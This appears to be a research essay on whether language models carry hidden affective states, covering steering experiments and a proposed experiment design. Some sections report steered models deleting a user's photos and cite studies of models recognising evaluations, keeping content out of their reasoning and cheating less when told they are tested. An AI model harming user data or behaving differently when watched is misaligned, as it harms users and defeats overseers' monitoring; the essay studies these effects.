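Steering changed what the models wrote. In one conversation, OLMo-2-32B described the zone with negative steering as "downright terrifying", with flickering lights and a crushing silence, while the other zone had music and laughter. It then chose the zone with the music. The transcript alone can explain that choice, without a hidden state, since anyone who read it would probably choose the same way.

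### Subtracting the effect of the words

Berg and Kaiser measured preference with a choice margin,

*m*(*c*) = ln *p*ₛ(*c*) − ln *p*ᵤ(*c*),

where *p*ₛ is the probability the model gives to the name of the steered zone, *p*ᵤ is the probability it gives to the name of the unsteered one, and *c* is the cache it uses when it answers. A positive margin favors the steered zone.

They computed the margin twice for each conversation. One calculation used the original cache, which the model had built partly under steering. For the other, the model processed the finished transcript again with no steering, which produced a cache that reflected only the words. The margin with this unsteered cache measures the text channel. Whatever the original cache adds is the hidden-state channel:

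hidden-state channel = *m*(original cache) − *m*(unsteered cache).

In a hypothetical example, positive steering gives a margin of 2.5 with the original cache and 1.6 with the unsteered one. The words then account for 1.6 of the margin and the stored activations for the other 0.9. In any single conversation, the 1.6 might also include a bias toward one zone's name, but random assignment makes such biases cancel out over many conversations.

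The subtraction does not rule out that the stored activations matter only because they agree with gloomy or cheerful text, since the model wrote the words under steering. Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a fixed-text version, in which the model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering, then processed the finished text again with steering only during the passages about one zone.

In one of these conversations, OLMo had described Zone W6 as a cozy room with a fire and Zone H0 as a sterile laboratory. The words alone gave W6 a margin of 1.78 over H0. When the researchers added positive steering to the W6 passages without changing the words, the margin rose to 3.53. The hidden-state channel therefore contributed 1.75, which multiplies the odds of choosing W6 by about 5.8. If W6 and H0 are the only possible answers, the probability of W6 rises from 86 to 97 percent. OLMo chose W6 both times,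 so recording only its answers would have missed the effect.

### Seven models and several controls

In OLMo, stronger positive steering raised the margin and stronger negative steering lowered it, both through the words and through the cache. The hidden-state effect was robust in five of the seven open models that Berg and Kaiser tested. It was weak or inconsistent in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, and Gemma tended to disfavor a steered zone whether the steering was positive or negative. Estimates from the fixed-text version were close to those from the original, although a direct comparison found detectable differences of 11 to 16 percent in three models.

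When the models were asked which zone to *avoid*, the steering effect changed sign in every model that had shown it with the original question. If steering only made a zone's name more likely to be produced, the models should have named the steered zone more often in answer to both questions. When Berg and Kaiser averaged the two questions, valence steering had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models, though in Qwen3-32B this came entirely from the question about avoiding.

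Steering could also have damaged the model's memory of the descriptions. The researchers asked each model to repeat its first passage about a zone word for word. Accuracy stayed about the same in five models but fell in Gemma and Mistral when steering was strong. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the cache stores a passage's emotional tone separately from its content. But copying is a narrow test of memory, because a model could reproduce "soft, golden light" perfectly while treating the phrase as more pleasant than before.

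That objection does not apply to a version with no descriptions. Each visit consisted of only the zone's name and an empty reply, so the model had no passage to reinterpret. Steering still shifted choices in the expected direction in every model, and a random direction had as large an effect only in Gemma.

The remaining control is less convincing. Berg and Kaiser built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow, and injected them at the same strength. These had smaller effects on choice in the five models with a clear valence effect. But choosing where to continue is largely a matter of choosing the better place, and pleasantness bears on that much more than size does. A fairer test would be to steer toward "large" during visits to one zone and later ask which zone is larger. Berg and Kaiser did ask about size and pace, but they kept the steering on during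 the question, so the answers don't show what the cache had stored.

### When the effect appears in training

OLMo's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could give the same transcripts to each. The hidden-state effect was small in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. It grew somewhat after training on example responses and neared its final size during direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely.

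The valence direction hardly changed. Directions computed separately at each stage had cosine similarities above 0.995, where 1 means identical. The base model therefore already distinguished pleasant from unpleasant text, but it did not yet use the distinction to choose. Berg and Kaiser compare this to how reinforcement gives an animal a stake in its own states.

A simpler explanation is that preference training taught OLMo to answer questions about preferences sensibly. The text channel grew during the same stage, so the base model had also made little use of written descriptions that plainly favored one zone. A model that makes little use of explicit descriptions is unlikely to act on a fainter signal in its hidden state. The developmental result shows when OLMo began to choose by valence, but not whether the valence belonged to a state of the model or to its information about the zones.

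### Maya's visits

If the cache stores something like a memory of how the model felt, it should matter whether the researchers steer the model during its own visits or someone else's. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the fixed-text conversations in the third person, so that a woman called Maya visited the zones. They steered the model during the passages about her visits to one zone, then asked which zone it would choose for itself.

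Steering Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits did. The table gives the ratio of the first effect to the second, so 1 means they were equal.

| Version | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in a zone or leave it | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Choose or avoid being sent to a zone | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation | 0.88 | 0.80 | not tested |

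The first two rows come from separate conversations for each visitor. Different wordings of the question gave ratios from 0.64 to 1.22, and no model consistently favored its own visits. When the model and Maya shared a conversation, the model's own visits counted somewhat more. But predictions of Maya's choice depended more on her visits, so the models may simply give extra weight to the experience of whoever is choosing. In OLMo, random directions produced the same asymmetry.

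Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone a third person, Sam, would choose. Sam had never been to either zone, yet steering changed the predictions about him at least as much as it changed the model's own choice. In another test, they asked OLMo and Qwen2.5 whether they would rather return to a zone, to the thoughts they had there or to the way they felt there. Steering did not consistently affect answers about thoughts and feelings more than answers about the zone.

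The researchers conclude that the trace is mainly a value attached to the zone. The closest animal test is conditioned place preference, in which an animal comes to prefer a place where something good has happened to it. These models form the preference just as readily when the good thing happens to someone else.

The simpler account, in which the model has stored "this zone is bad", explains all of these results without adding a feeling. But the affective-state account remains possible. The steering changed the same network whether the text was about Maya or about the model, so the model might have been in the induced state both times. A woman who feels ill while reading about a friend's holiday may misattribute her nausea to the resort, dislike it, and even expect a stranger to dislike it. Affect-as-information could explain the predictions about Sam in the same way.

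### A stored value and a lasting mood

The fixed-text experiment rules out priming by visible words, since the two conversations have the same words. But a concept can be active in the model without its word appearing in the text. Berg and Kaiser made their direction from passages about good and bad situations, so adding it to the tokens about Zone W6 may mark W6 as "pleasant" in the hidden state, and attention may then retrieve that mark when the model chooses. That would be priming by a hidden concept of valence, and none of the controls excludes it. Such directions can also carry other information. Fan's gratitude direction, for example, mixed feeling with topic and the wording of the instructions.

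The design also could not have detected a general mood. If six unpleasant visits had left OLMo in a gloomy mood, that mood would have affected its view of both zones equally and largely canceled out of the margin. The margin therefore mainly reflects the difference between what the model had stored about the two zones. A choice between those zones is a near outcome, about as close to the source as an outcome can be. Berg and Kaiser tested only choices between zone names, and they suggest extending the method to choices between tasks.

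The effect also doesn't require a process that sustains itself after the steering stops. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested for such a process within a single pass through a network. They used steering directions for word tasks such as translating English into Spanish, adding a direction at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If adding the direction had started a self-sustaining process, much of its effect should have survived the subtraction. But subtracting it early eliminated the task-specific effect in two models and four tasks. The effect survived only when they subtracted the direction late in the network, where unrelated directions of the same size were also beginning to affect the answer.

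This doesn't contradict Berg and Kaiser, because the effect of steering can also last through the altered keys and values in the cache. That trace can last as a stored record, whereas a mood persists by continuing to shape what the person does next.

Shih and colleagues also found that their steering directions were 26 and 77 times larger than the changes that ordinary prompts produced at the same point. Scaled down to match those changes, the directions had almost no effect. Steering experiments may therefore show how a model behaves under a disturbance that no story could cause. This worry is smaller for hidden valence, because Berg and Kaiser could still detect the effect in the three models where they cut the strength of each exposure to one thirty-second. However, they did not compare even this reduced strength with the change an emotional story produces.

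The same paper describes a hidden change that clearly does function as a state. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one. They then edited part of that position in the activations and left the written token alone. The model applied the next move to the hidden position 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in the other. When they swapped the next move for a different one, the answer changed to match. By their criterion, an edit changes a state only if later computation uses the new value according to that state's rules.

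Berg and Kaiser's question about which zone to avoid is a modest test of the same kind, since one trace produces opposite answers to opposite questions. The hidden valence passes, but a stored belief that a zone is pleasant would pass too. The rules that distinguish an affective state from such a belief concern how broadly it affects the model, for instance whether it also changes judgments about things the model was not reading about at the time.

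### A direction for pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation more closely tied to the model itself. They built a direction that separates sentences about pain, including grief and humiliation, from sentences about fear, anger and painless bodily sensations. In 25 open models, they measured activity along this direction just before the model replied, with zero set to the average across all their test conversations. Activity averaged +0.43 when a user had insulted, rejected or otherwise mistreated the model, −0.35 in neutral conversations and −0.60 when a user described their own suffering.

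Unlike the Maya result, this looks like a state that belongs to one party, though that party may not be the model. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant was abusive and the user was about to reply, the score was +0.46. Telling the model that the next speaker was a nurse or a talking teapot made little difference. The direction may represent harm to whoever speaks next, much as the emotion vectors in Claude follow the current speaker. Ferrara, using different sentences, found that in later layers the direction responded more strongly to an insult aimed at a coworker than to the same insult aimed at the assistant.

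The researchers then had models choose between two buttons while the steering was on. They had first trained the models to stop denying that they had feelings. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B chose the harmful button under different kinds of steering.

| Harmful button and alternative | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
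| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the model's own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

These effects are large, and the second row shows a sharp difference between pain and sadness, but it is less clear that they reflect anything like a motive. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52 percent of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse. Unlike the effect of hidden valence, the effect of pain steering did not reverse when the question did.

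Steering also made the model less likely to seek relief. It pressed a button that would relieve its pain with no downside 56 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when it was not steered. The researchers had claimed in the title of an earlier version of the paper that models act to relieve the pain, but they have since dropped that interpretation. They now suggest that the direction disrupts harm avoidance, possibly in the way that inescapable pain makes an animal passive. The effects also depend on a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button came first.

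Qwen never chose to delete the photos in 140 conversations where a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit it, although the pain direction was active in conversations of that kind. Deleting family photos is an extreme response, so the mistreatment may still have had milder effects. But activity along a direction in an ordinary conversation need not have the same consequences as steering along it.

Berg and Kaiser did find something like relief-seeking with their valence direction. They gave OLMo a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. OLMo used the tool on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, 4 to 5 percent under positive steering and about 7 percent under random directions. When they steered with the pain direction, OLMo used it on only 2 to 5 percent of turns. Because OLMo was writing while steered, it may have been responding to its own gloomy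 words rather than directly to the steering. Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that their design does not separate these two possibilities.

### Acting on a state without reporting it

Ferrara tested whether models can report that the pain direction is active. While a model answered a neutral question, he steered it toward pain, sadness, fear or a random direction, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. Like Berg and Kaiser, he ran each transcript through the model both with the steering re-applied and as plain text, and compared the two.

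Qwen2.5-32B named the pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. But a probe on its activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness almost perfectly. The probe was much less accurate when the model had only the text. Asking for the report while the steering was still on made little difference. At about the dose used in the button experiments, no model named pain in more than 1.9 percent of reports. At a higher dose, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 38 percent of reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38 percent of neutral passages it was told someone else had written, so the steering had affected its judgments of emotion in general.

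Ferrara also repeated the button experiments. Under pain steering, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos rather than turn on a lamp in 80 to 83 percent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 percent under sadness steering. This confirms the contrast that Tagliabue and colleagues reported. Some of the other choices depended heavily on the order of the buttons. Without the extra training, the model deleted the user's files to relieve its pain in 67 percent of trials when the delete button came first and in 9 percent when it came second.

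The models acted on the state but did not report it more often. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, re-applying the steering to the finished transcript lowered reports of pain from 4.6 percent with the text alone to 2.0 percent, and reports of any change from 10.4 to 3.8 percent. The few reports of pain seem to have come mostly from the transcript's text, since the descriptions of the buttons mention pain.

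Self-reports and behavior can therefore change independently. The anxiety scores of GPT-4 and Claude-1 rose, but the increase was not linked to their bias. Qwen's choices changed drastically even though its self-reports indicated that nothing had happened.

Training a model to report its states may not solve this. Ferrara trained small add-on networks that named the injected direction correctly on every new task, even though the visible text was the same whichever direction was injected. But when he trained one on six directions, including pain, fear and joy, and then injected sadness, which was not among them, Qwen2.5-7B reported pain every time.

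## Designing an experiment that separates the three explanations

Steering a model while keeping the text fixed shows that the model can act on something the text does not contain. However, Berg and Kaiser measured only the model's choices between the places where it had been steered. Tests on more distant outcomes have other weaknesses. A laboratory could make up for many of these weaknesses by running several tests in one experiment, with the same stories and model.

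The model should have open weights so that researchers can steer it and read the probability of each answer. In each conversation, a user asks for a short text, and the researchers paste in a prewritten one as the model's reply so that every run starts from the same words. The user then asks an unrelated question.

### The inductions

The main induction is an emotional event told in the first person without emotion words. For example, a driver on an icy bridge can describe the steering wheel turning uselessly in his hands, but he can't say he was terrified. In a matched neutral version of about the same length, the same driver crosses safely.

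*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 192 pairs of this kind, covering eight emotions and six types of situation. In one story, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he checks the fund and finds that it has grown. The two versions are 82 and 81 words long.

These pairs are all in the third person, so a laboratory would have to adapt them. The numbers in each pair should also match, but the college fund has a "zero balance" in one version and has grown by four percent in the other. A stray number can influence a later estimate. In one experiment in Bose (2026), *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B was given an arbitrary number before estimating an invented quantity, and its estimates were very close to that number. The number had no effect when the model could already answer correctly.

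A story without emotion words can still contain vocabulary that tends to accompany them. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used stories that each conveyed one of twelve emotions without naming it. Each word had a vector, a fixed list of numbers that reflects which other words it tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of a story's words, ignoring word order, identified the emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. So a difference between the accident and the safe crossing could still come from priming by words such as "skid" and "guardrail".

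Alphabetized lists can test whether the words alone cause the spillover. In some conversations, the model's reply is a list of emotion words, such as "dread" and "panic", or a list of neutral words. In others, the reply lists every word of the accident story or the safe-crossing story in alphabetical order. The remaining conversations contain a third-person version of either story, or no text.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
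|---|---|
| Accident and safe crossing | The emotional event, along with its vocabulary |
| Emotion words and neutral words | Emotion words without an event |
| Alphabetized accident and alphabetized safe crossing | The story's vocabulary without its plot |
| First-person gap and third-person gap | The narrator's voice |
| Safe crossing and no text | The presence of any story |

The gap is the difference between answers after the accident and answers after the safe crossing. A smaller gap when the story is told in the third person might only mean that this version induces the emotion less strongly. An accident is also more vivid than a safe crossing, which may itself contribute to the gap. Keeman's collection includes 48 vivid passages with no human stakes, such as a description of a lathe cutting brass. These could show whether vividness alone changes the answers.

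### What each explanation predicts

The near question could ask about road deaths and the distant one about a company's proposed logo. Before the experiment, independent raters would score how closely each question relates to the story. In the table, a dagger (†) marks predictions that at least two explanations share.

| Test | Semantic priming | Affective state | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near question | Shift † | Shift † | Shift † |
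| Distant question | Little or no shift | Shift † | Shift † |
| Naming the story as the source | Shift may shrink † | Shift shrinks † | Shift shrinks † |
| Neutral filler | Fades like the effect of an unemotional story | Fades more slowly † | Fades more slowly if the speaker stays the same † |
| Familiar change in style, such as haste | No change | Change † | Change † |
| Obscure change in style, such as weaker word priming | No change † | Change | No change † |
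| Answer from a new speaker | Shift remains † | Shift remains † | Shift disappears |
| Steering during fixed text, then a distant question | Little or no shift | Shift † | Shift † |

Two rows are needed to separate all three explanations: the distant question and the new speaker. If only the answer to the near question shifts, priming is the best explanation. If the answer to the distant question also shifts, the effect should disappear with a new speaker under the persona account but remain under the affective-state account.

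This holds only for a state of the whole model, not for one that belongs to the driver, so the researchers have to specify in advance which kind they are testing for. The new speaker, the accountant, should also have a fairly bland personality, because a strong one could hide the story's influence. When Bose's model had to respond to a burdensome request, a one-sentence description of an agreeable character made it comply every time, and a disagreeable one made it almost always refuse. Whether the other party had done it a favor first made no difference.

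Only an affective state predicts that sadness will weaken word priming, an obscure change in style. But the human evidence for this effect is uncertain, so failing to find it would be only weak evidence against a state. Naming the source of the induced emotion is the least useful test, because the remark can also act as a request or a cue to stop playing the driver.

For the steering test, researchers should derive the emotion direction from a separate set of third-person texts. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses such texts because first-person writing and role-play can change the extracted direction.

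### Combining the results

The researchers can combine the results using Bayes' rule. They multiply each explanation's current probability by the probability of the observed result under that explanation, then rescale the three products to add up to one. This example uses invented probabilities, and each explanation starts with a one-third chance of being the main cause of the spillover.

| Result | Chance if priming | Chance if state | Chance if persona | Updated probabilities (priming, state, persona) |
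|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant answer shifts | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 13%, 47%, 40% |
| Shift remains with a new speaker | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 21%, 64%, 16% |
| Shift shrinks when the source is named | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 16%, 68%, 17% |

After the first result, for example, the probability of an affective state is 0.7 / (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.6), or 47 percent. The new speaker raises it by 17 points, and naming the source adds only four. (Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

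The conclusion depends on the assumed probabilities. Someone who thinks models strongly link all unpleasant concepts might give priming a 50 percent chance of shifting the distant answer, which would lower the final probability of an affective state from 68 to 55 percent. Researchers should choose the assumed probabilities before seeing the results and report how much the conclusion changes under other reasonable choices.

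Multiplying also assumes that, under each explanation, one result doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the researchers ask about a logo, a job applicant and a vacation plan, and all three answers become gloomier. If the results were independent, they would favor an affective state over priming by a factor of (0.7 / 0.2)³, or about 43.

But priming might affect distant questions only by activating a very broad concept such as "bad", which would shift all three answers or none. The chance of three shifts under priming would then be 0.2, not 0.2³. If a state also shifts all three or none, three shifts are only 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5, times as likely under a state as under priming, the same ratio as for one shift. With equal priors and only these two explanations, the probability of a state would be 78 percent, instead of the 98 percent that independent shifts would give. Testing whether the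 alphabetized accident story shifts the same answers would be more useful than adding a fourth distant question.

### Counting independent observations

Running ten stories a thousand times each produces 10,000 answers, but answers to the same story tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* answers per prompt and *n* answers in total,

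design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

effective sample size = *n* / design effect.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258. The design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258, or 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. An emotion experiment could have a very different ρ, but the same value illustrates why the number of stories matters:

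| Stories | Runs per story | Total answers | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 258.7 | 39 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 602 |

The larger set of stories gives about 15 times as much information with a fifth of the runs. With only ten stories, even unlimited runs could not raise the effective sample size above 10 / 0.258, or about 39.

Statistical corrections can't fully compensate for having so few stories. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when answers within a group resemble each other. But clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model that represented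 the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should across sample sizes.

A simple approach is to average the runs for each version of a story, subtract the neutral average from the emotional one, and analyze one difference per pair. Bose released 41,904 trials but doesn't treat them as independent. Each of Bose's experiments used one fixed scenario for the textbook task and one for the invented task, so repeated runs provide little evidence about whether a difference between the tasks would hold for other scenarios.

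### Null results and advance plans

The table includes several predictions of no change. A statistically insignificant result is not enough to confirm them, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a change. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They might decide in advance to ignore effects smaller than 0.1 in log-odds, which is about two percentage points when the starting probability is 30 percent. They can then call an effect negligible if its 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

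Suppose the average shift is 0.02 and the differences between story pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 0.5 / √200, or 0.035, and the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, which is narrow enough to call the effect negligible. With 20 pairs, the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.21, so the same average shift would be inconclusive.

Researchers should preregister the stories, the questions and their relatedness scores, the main comparisons, the equivalence margin and the probabilities used in the Bayesian calculation. They could use half of the stories to choose details such as the steering strength, then fix everything and run the other half once. They should divide the stories by situation, because the held-out stories would not be new if, for example, stories about college funds appeared in both halves.

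The plan also has to cover replies that don't answer the question. After a distressing story, a model might offer sympathy instead of an estimate. In one of Bose's experiments, on dividing points between groups, the model refused 23.8 percent of the time without a persona and about 2 percent with one. If refusal rates differ between conditions, comparing only the completed answers could create a difference unrelated to the manipulation.

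If the laboratory repeats the experiment on a commercial model, it should run all the conditions in random order over the same period. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that an unannounced update to the model between two rounds of testing can look like an effect of the treatment.

### Models that recognize the experiment

Participants who guess a study's purpose may behave as they think the researchers expect, a problem psychologists call demand characteristics. In people, the problem may be smaller than it sounds. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results.

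Some models react much more strongly. Bose adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When the prompt presented this as a routine task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt called it a replication of the Asch experiment, the model followed the group 83.3 percent of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models' answers hardly changed between the two prompts. Bose notes that the word "conformity" may itself act as an instruction, so the result is not clear evidence that the model recognized the experiment.

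A mood questionnaire between the accident and the logo could also reveal the purpose of the experiment and add more emotion words. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes work by Salecha and colleagues in which models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough items to infer that they were being assessed. Researchers should therefore use separate conversations to check whether the induction worked.

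Newer models often suspect they are being tested even without such a clue. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute published in December, warns that models are becoming harder to monitor. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute found that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Models may be less suspicious of a question about a logo than of a safety test, but researchers can't assume they won't suspect that it is a test.

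Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to check whether it has recognized an experiment, because the model could recognize one without mentioning it. The institute also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

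A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem for this experiment only if it changes the answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts but gave little indication of how behavior changed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such a change directly in a small experiment. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent. In the earlier Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work tentative, but the contrast suggests that researchers should repeat this check for each new model.

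The spillover experiment could use a similar manipulation. In some conversations, the researchers would first tell the model that the study tests whether upsetting stories make later judgments gloomier. In others, they would say it tests whether such stories make later judgments more hopeful, and in the rest they would not mention a study. If the effect reverses when the stated hypothesis does, the model is probably giving the expected answer.

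The effect could also be partly genuine. Suppose the gap between the emotional and neutral stories is 0.5 in log-odds when the gloomy hypothesis is stated and 0.1 when the hopeful one is. If the two statements have equal and opposite effects, the underlying gap is the average of these figures, 0.3, and each statement shifts it by 0.2. A gap of 0.4 with no stated hypothesis would then suggest that the model had partly inferred the purpose of the experiment.

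Researchers can also ask the model what it thinks the conversation is for. They can copy the conversation just before the logo question and ask in the copy, so the question doesn't affect the original. With a human participant, they have to wait until the end to ask, when the participant's earlier answers may influence the reply.
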